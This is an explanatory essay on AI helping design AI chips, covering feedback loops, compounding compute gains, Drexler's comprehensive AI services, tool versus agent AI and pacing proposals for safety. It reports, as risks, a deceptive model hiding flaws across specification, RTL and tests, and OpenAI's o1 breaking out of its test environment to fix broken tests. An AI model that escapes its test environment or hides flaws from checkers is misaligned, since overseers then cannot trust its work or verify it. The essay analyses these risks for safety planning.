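Chip design, unlike structural biology or app development, produces the hardware that AI runs on. If AI helps engineers design better chips, AI companies get more computing for their money. They can use it to build better AI, which can help design the next chips. Parts of this loop already exist. Google's TPUs contain AlphaChip's layouts, and OpenAI's models improved circuits in Jalapeño. Some safety researchers worry that the loop will leave people less time to learn how to control much more capable systems.

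### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own progress. They expect AI to benefit soonest through software and latest through chip production. The times in the table are rough.

| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before AI benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and code | Companies run the new code or train a new model (days to months) |
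| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the processes that make them | Factories make the new chips and companies install them (about a year or more) |
| Chip production | The number of chips made | Companies build more factories (several years) |

AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time belongs to the software loop, even though it came from code written for a particular chip, because Google could use the code without manufacturing anything. Jalapeño belongs to the chip-technology loop. By the time its chips were due to enter service, OpenAI had much better models than the ones that had helped with the design.

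This kind of loop does not necessarily accelerate. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to keep improving at the same rate. Each generation of chips would bring a larger gain than the last, or arrive sooner, only if AI added research effort faster than the problems got harder.

### How a 10% gain compounds

Suppose AI tools add 10% to the computing that a dollar buys in each chip generation, on top of what engineers would have achieved anyway. After n generations, the same money buys 1.1ⁿ times as much computing as it would have without the tools.

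| Length of a generation | Extra gain per year | Total after ten years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 2.59 times | 7.3 years |
| Two years | 4.9% | 1.61 times | 14.5 years |

If each generation took two years, the tools would have to add 21% each time to match the one-year schedule. So a tool that gets chips out sooner can be worth as much as one that improves them.

Both gains are modest compared with the industry's ordinary progress. If computing per dollar doubles every two years without AI's help, it grows 32-fold in ten years. An extra 10% per two-year generation would raise that to about 52-fold.

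Even 10% may be too high, because the gains reported for AlphaChip and for OpenAI's models apply only to parts of a chip. Companies also keep older chips running for years, so their total computing power grows more slowly than the performance of their newest chips.

### Where AI progress comes from

Better chips are only one source of progress in AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that gains in models' capabilities in recent years have come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training and running models that get more out of the same computing power. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Yet he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

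The two statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need a lot of computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45.

If chips improve by 10% and nothing else changes, software progress becomes about 4.4% faster (1.1^0.45 ≈ 1.044) and stays that much faster for as long as the company has the extra computing power. The company can also train a model with 10% more operations, but this is a one-time gain that does not change the pace of progress.

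The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the chip loop speeds itself up. Suppose the 10% gain per generation grows in proportion to the speed of software progress. Computing per dollar then grows by a factor of 1.68 in five generations and 3.3 in ten, compared with 1.61 and 2.6 if the gain stays at 10%. So the loop accelerates, but it takes ten to twenty years to make much difference. The calculation also ignores the growing difficulty of chip research.

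Some algorithms also need large amounts of computing to be useful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Better chips would help a company achieve that larger gain, though the company might count it as algorithmic progress. Davidson thinks the effect on companies' own figures is small, because they probably measure progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

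The evidence for acceleration so far comes mostly from software. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The research organisation METR then studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration.

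Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic's progress is already at least twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. He argues that a company has good reason to buy more computing power for its researchers when they become more productive, and that this added computing power explains much of the speedup.

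In AI research, as in a chip project, speeding up one step speeds up the whole by less. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and labour is only one input. If researchers work faster but still have to wait for computing to run their experiments, better chips become more valuable. Using AI to design better chips for AI may therefore matter most once AI has automated much of the research labour and computing is the main bottleneck.

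### Drexler's case for many bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI can progress rapidly without a single agent that rewrites its own code. Many early writers on AI safety expected the danger to come from such an agent, which would become far more capable than people and pursue goals of its own. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. Companies can do this piece by piece, with separate tools for designing networks, choosing settings and testing the results, so that AI improves AI without any single program improving itself.

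Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. Each service has a bounded task, and its developers can test it before anyone uses it. He expects a service to become more focused as it improves, because optimising it removes computing that doesn't serve the task, which would include any planning for world domination. Services can also check one another's work, as long as they are independent.

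Chip design up to 2025 largely matched Drexler's description, with separate tools such as NVCell and PrefixRL, conventional checking programs, and engineers who decided how to use the results. AI also improved AI in the way he describes. For example, AlphaEvolve used Gemini to speed up Gemini's training. Drexler expected people to keep defining what the tools search for, as AlphaEvolve's users do when they write an evaluator.

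Drexler did not foresee how much of the work a single model would do. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written four years after his report, argues that the report neglected foundation models, which learn from broad data and can then take on many tasks. The report had left the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for each job. OpenAI's chip work in 2026 fits the essay's criticism well.

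In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler restated his view that general intelligence is a property of flexible systems of services, which can include large language models. The AMD project fits this version of his view because it combined general models with separate Synopsys checkers.

His safety argument now depends on whether the checks remain independent. A proof that two circuits behave identically is equally valid whichever model wrote them. But if one general model writes the specification, the RTL and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three, and a deceptive model could hide something. Chip companies can avoid much of this risk by keeping conventional checkers. Fields without them would have to rely on different models or on people to do the checking.

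Drexler writes that bad actors could misuse AI services, that groups of services might start to behave like an agent, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents. Good services would also make it easier to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual task. He expects people to build AGI unless someone actively prevents them.

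### Keeping AI as a tool

Advocates of tool AI want to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI). Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued at a conference in November 2024 that tool AI could create an inspiring future "as long as we don't build AGI", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out the position at length. Aguirre, who runs the same institute, argued again for purpose-built tools under human control in the institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (May 2026).

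Aguirre's definition of a tool is broader than narrow AI. He sees the danger in systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. He considers a system with only one of these properties usually manageable, and thinks one with two needs great care. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, he argues that people should make the important decisions and that any autonomous system should come with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, ideally a mathematical proof.

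He accepts that holding back AGI would delay cures for diseases. But he argues that people can wait for AGI until they know how to build it safely, whereas they may not be able to undo a disaster.

AlphaChip, NVCell and PrefixRL support the claim that narrow tools can be very useful under human control. Chip engineers also routinely use proofs to check circuits, but a proof about a circuit is not evidence about the system that designed it. Even if an equivalence check guarantees that a multiplier designed by GPT-6.2 Astra works, the model might still behave badly when someone gives it access to email.

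The 2026 results make it harder to estimate how much would be lost by building only tool AI. Some of the largest recent gains on commercial chips came from general-purpose models, which a strict ban on general systems would rule out. Aguirre's proposal would allow general systems up to roughly human ability if people kept control of them, so chip companies might lose little. But companies also sell the models that help with chips as agents, and demand from chip designers helps pay for their development.

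### Do tools turn into agents?

Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of tool AI, used Google Maps as his example. It works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push people from tools to agents.

One is economic. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from better software to a factor of two. As the software improves, its owner gains more by removing the person. People may also stop being useful for checking the system's decisions. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as a wrong click.

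The other reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will usually outperform one given a fixed dataset. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also do anything a tool can, because it can choose not to act.

Chip design supports the economic argument for removing human approval during the search for designs, where AlphaEvolve and PrefixRL try far too many candidates for a person to approve each one. The argument is weaker at the end of the process. If engineers need three days to approve a design in a two-year project, removing them would speed up the project by less than half a per cent and could let through an error that delays it by months. Chip companies therefore have good reason to automate the trials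 and keep people at tape-out.

Reinforcement learning worked well for PrefixRL, but older methods often beat AlphaChip on open designs. Gwern acknowledges that reinforcement learning is a poor way to learn anything complex from scratch.

The essay also uses "agent" broadly enough to include programs that pose little danger. PrefixRL takes actions, but only on a diagram of an adder. Experimenting improves its designs without giving it any influence outside the diagram. A general model that operates design software has much more freedom, because it can run programs, change files and possibly use a network. The planned GPT-Synopsys is a step towards such a model, as Gwern would predict.

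*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that developers cannot keep AI models docile simply by wanting to, because training that makes models more effective also tends to make them more driven. The page cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and adds that companies are deliberately making their models more agentic because customers want this. The argument applies much more to general models that run design tools than to NVCell or PrefixRL. A chip company that uses general models this way should limit their access to files and networks as well as check the circuits.

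### Less time for safety work

A harmless tool can still bring dangerous systems closer. *LLMs as a planning overhang* describes this worry for language models that make plans but do not act on them. Such models may be useful and safe for years, but when capable agents arrive, those agents will have excellent planning tools from the first day. The essay considers whether it would be better to speed up research on agents and slow down work on the tools, so that agents arrive while there is less for them to exploit.

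Chips could create a similar overhang. If governments held back general AI for ten years while chip design continued, developers would have far more computing power when the restrictions ended. In the earlier example, the increase is 32-fold without AI tools and 52-fold with them, so most of the overhang would exist even without the tools.

Chip tools could also make limits on computing harder to enforce. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. Chips 10% faster would cut the number to 29,000, while an algorithm three times as efficient would cut it to fewer than 11,000. Better algorithms are therefore a bigger problem than faster chips for inspectors looking for secret training runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) raised this concern the day after Kaplan's statement, suggesting that clusters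 too small to monitor may already be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more computing.

Chip tools that provide 10% more computing would speed up overall AI progress by about 3%, if that extra computing makes software progress 4.4% faster and algorithms account for 60–80% of AI progress, as *My picture of the present in AI* estimates. A system that was five years away would arrive less than two months sooner. Gains from several generations of chips would add up to more, but only if there is time for them. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of the present acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. A chip that engineers began designing today would probably not be in service by then, even on Jalapeño's schedule.

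Cheaper computing can also help safety research, if companies use it for that. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing and move much of it from capabilities research to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. They estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so the cap would leave its capabilities researchers with less than a quarter of their previous computing. With a 10% gain per generation, chip tools would take about 15 generations to make up the loss. The proposal limits the share of computing, not the amount, so companies could make up the loss much sooner by buying more chips.

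Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how computing is divided, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better chips and better algorithms would both count toward such a limit if they improved pretraining. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn much of their skill at writing code and solving scientific problems.
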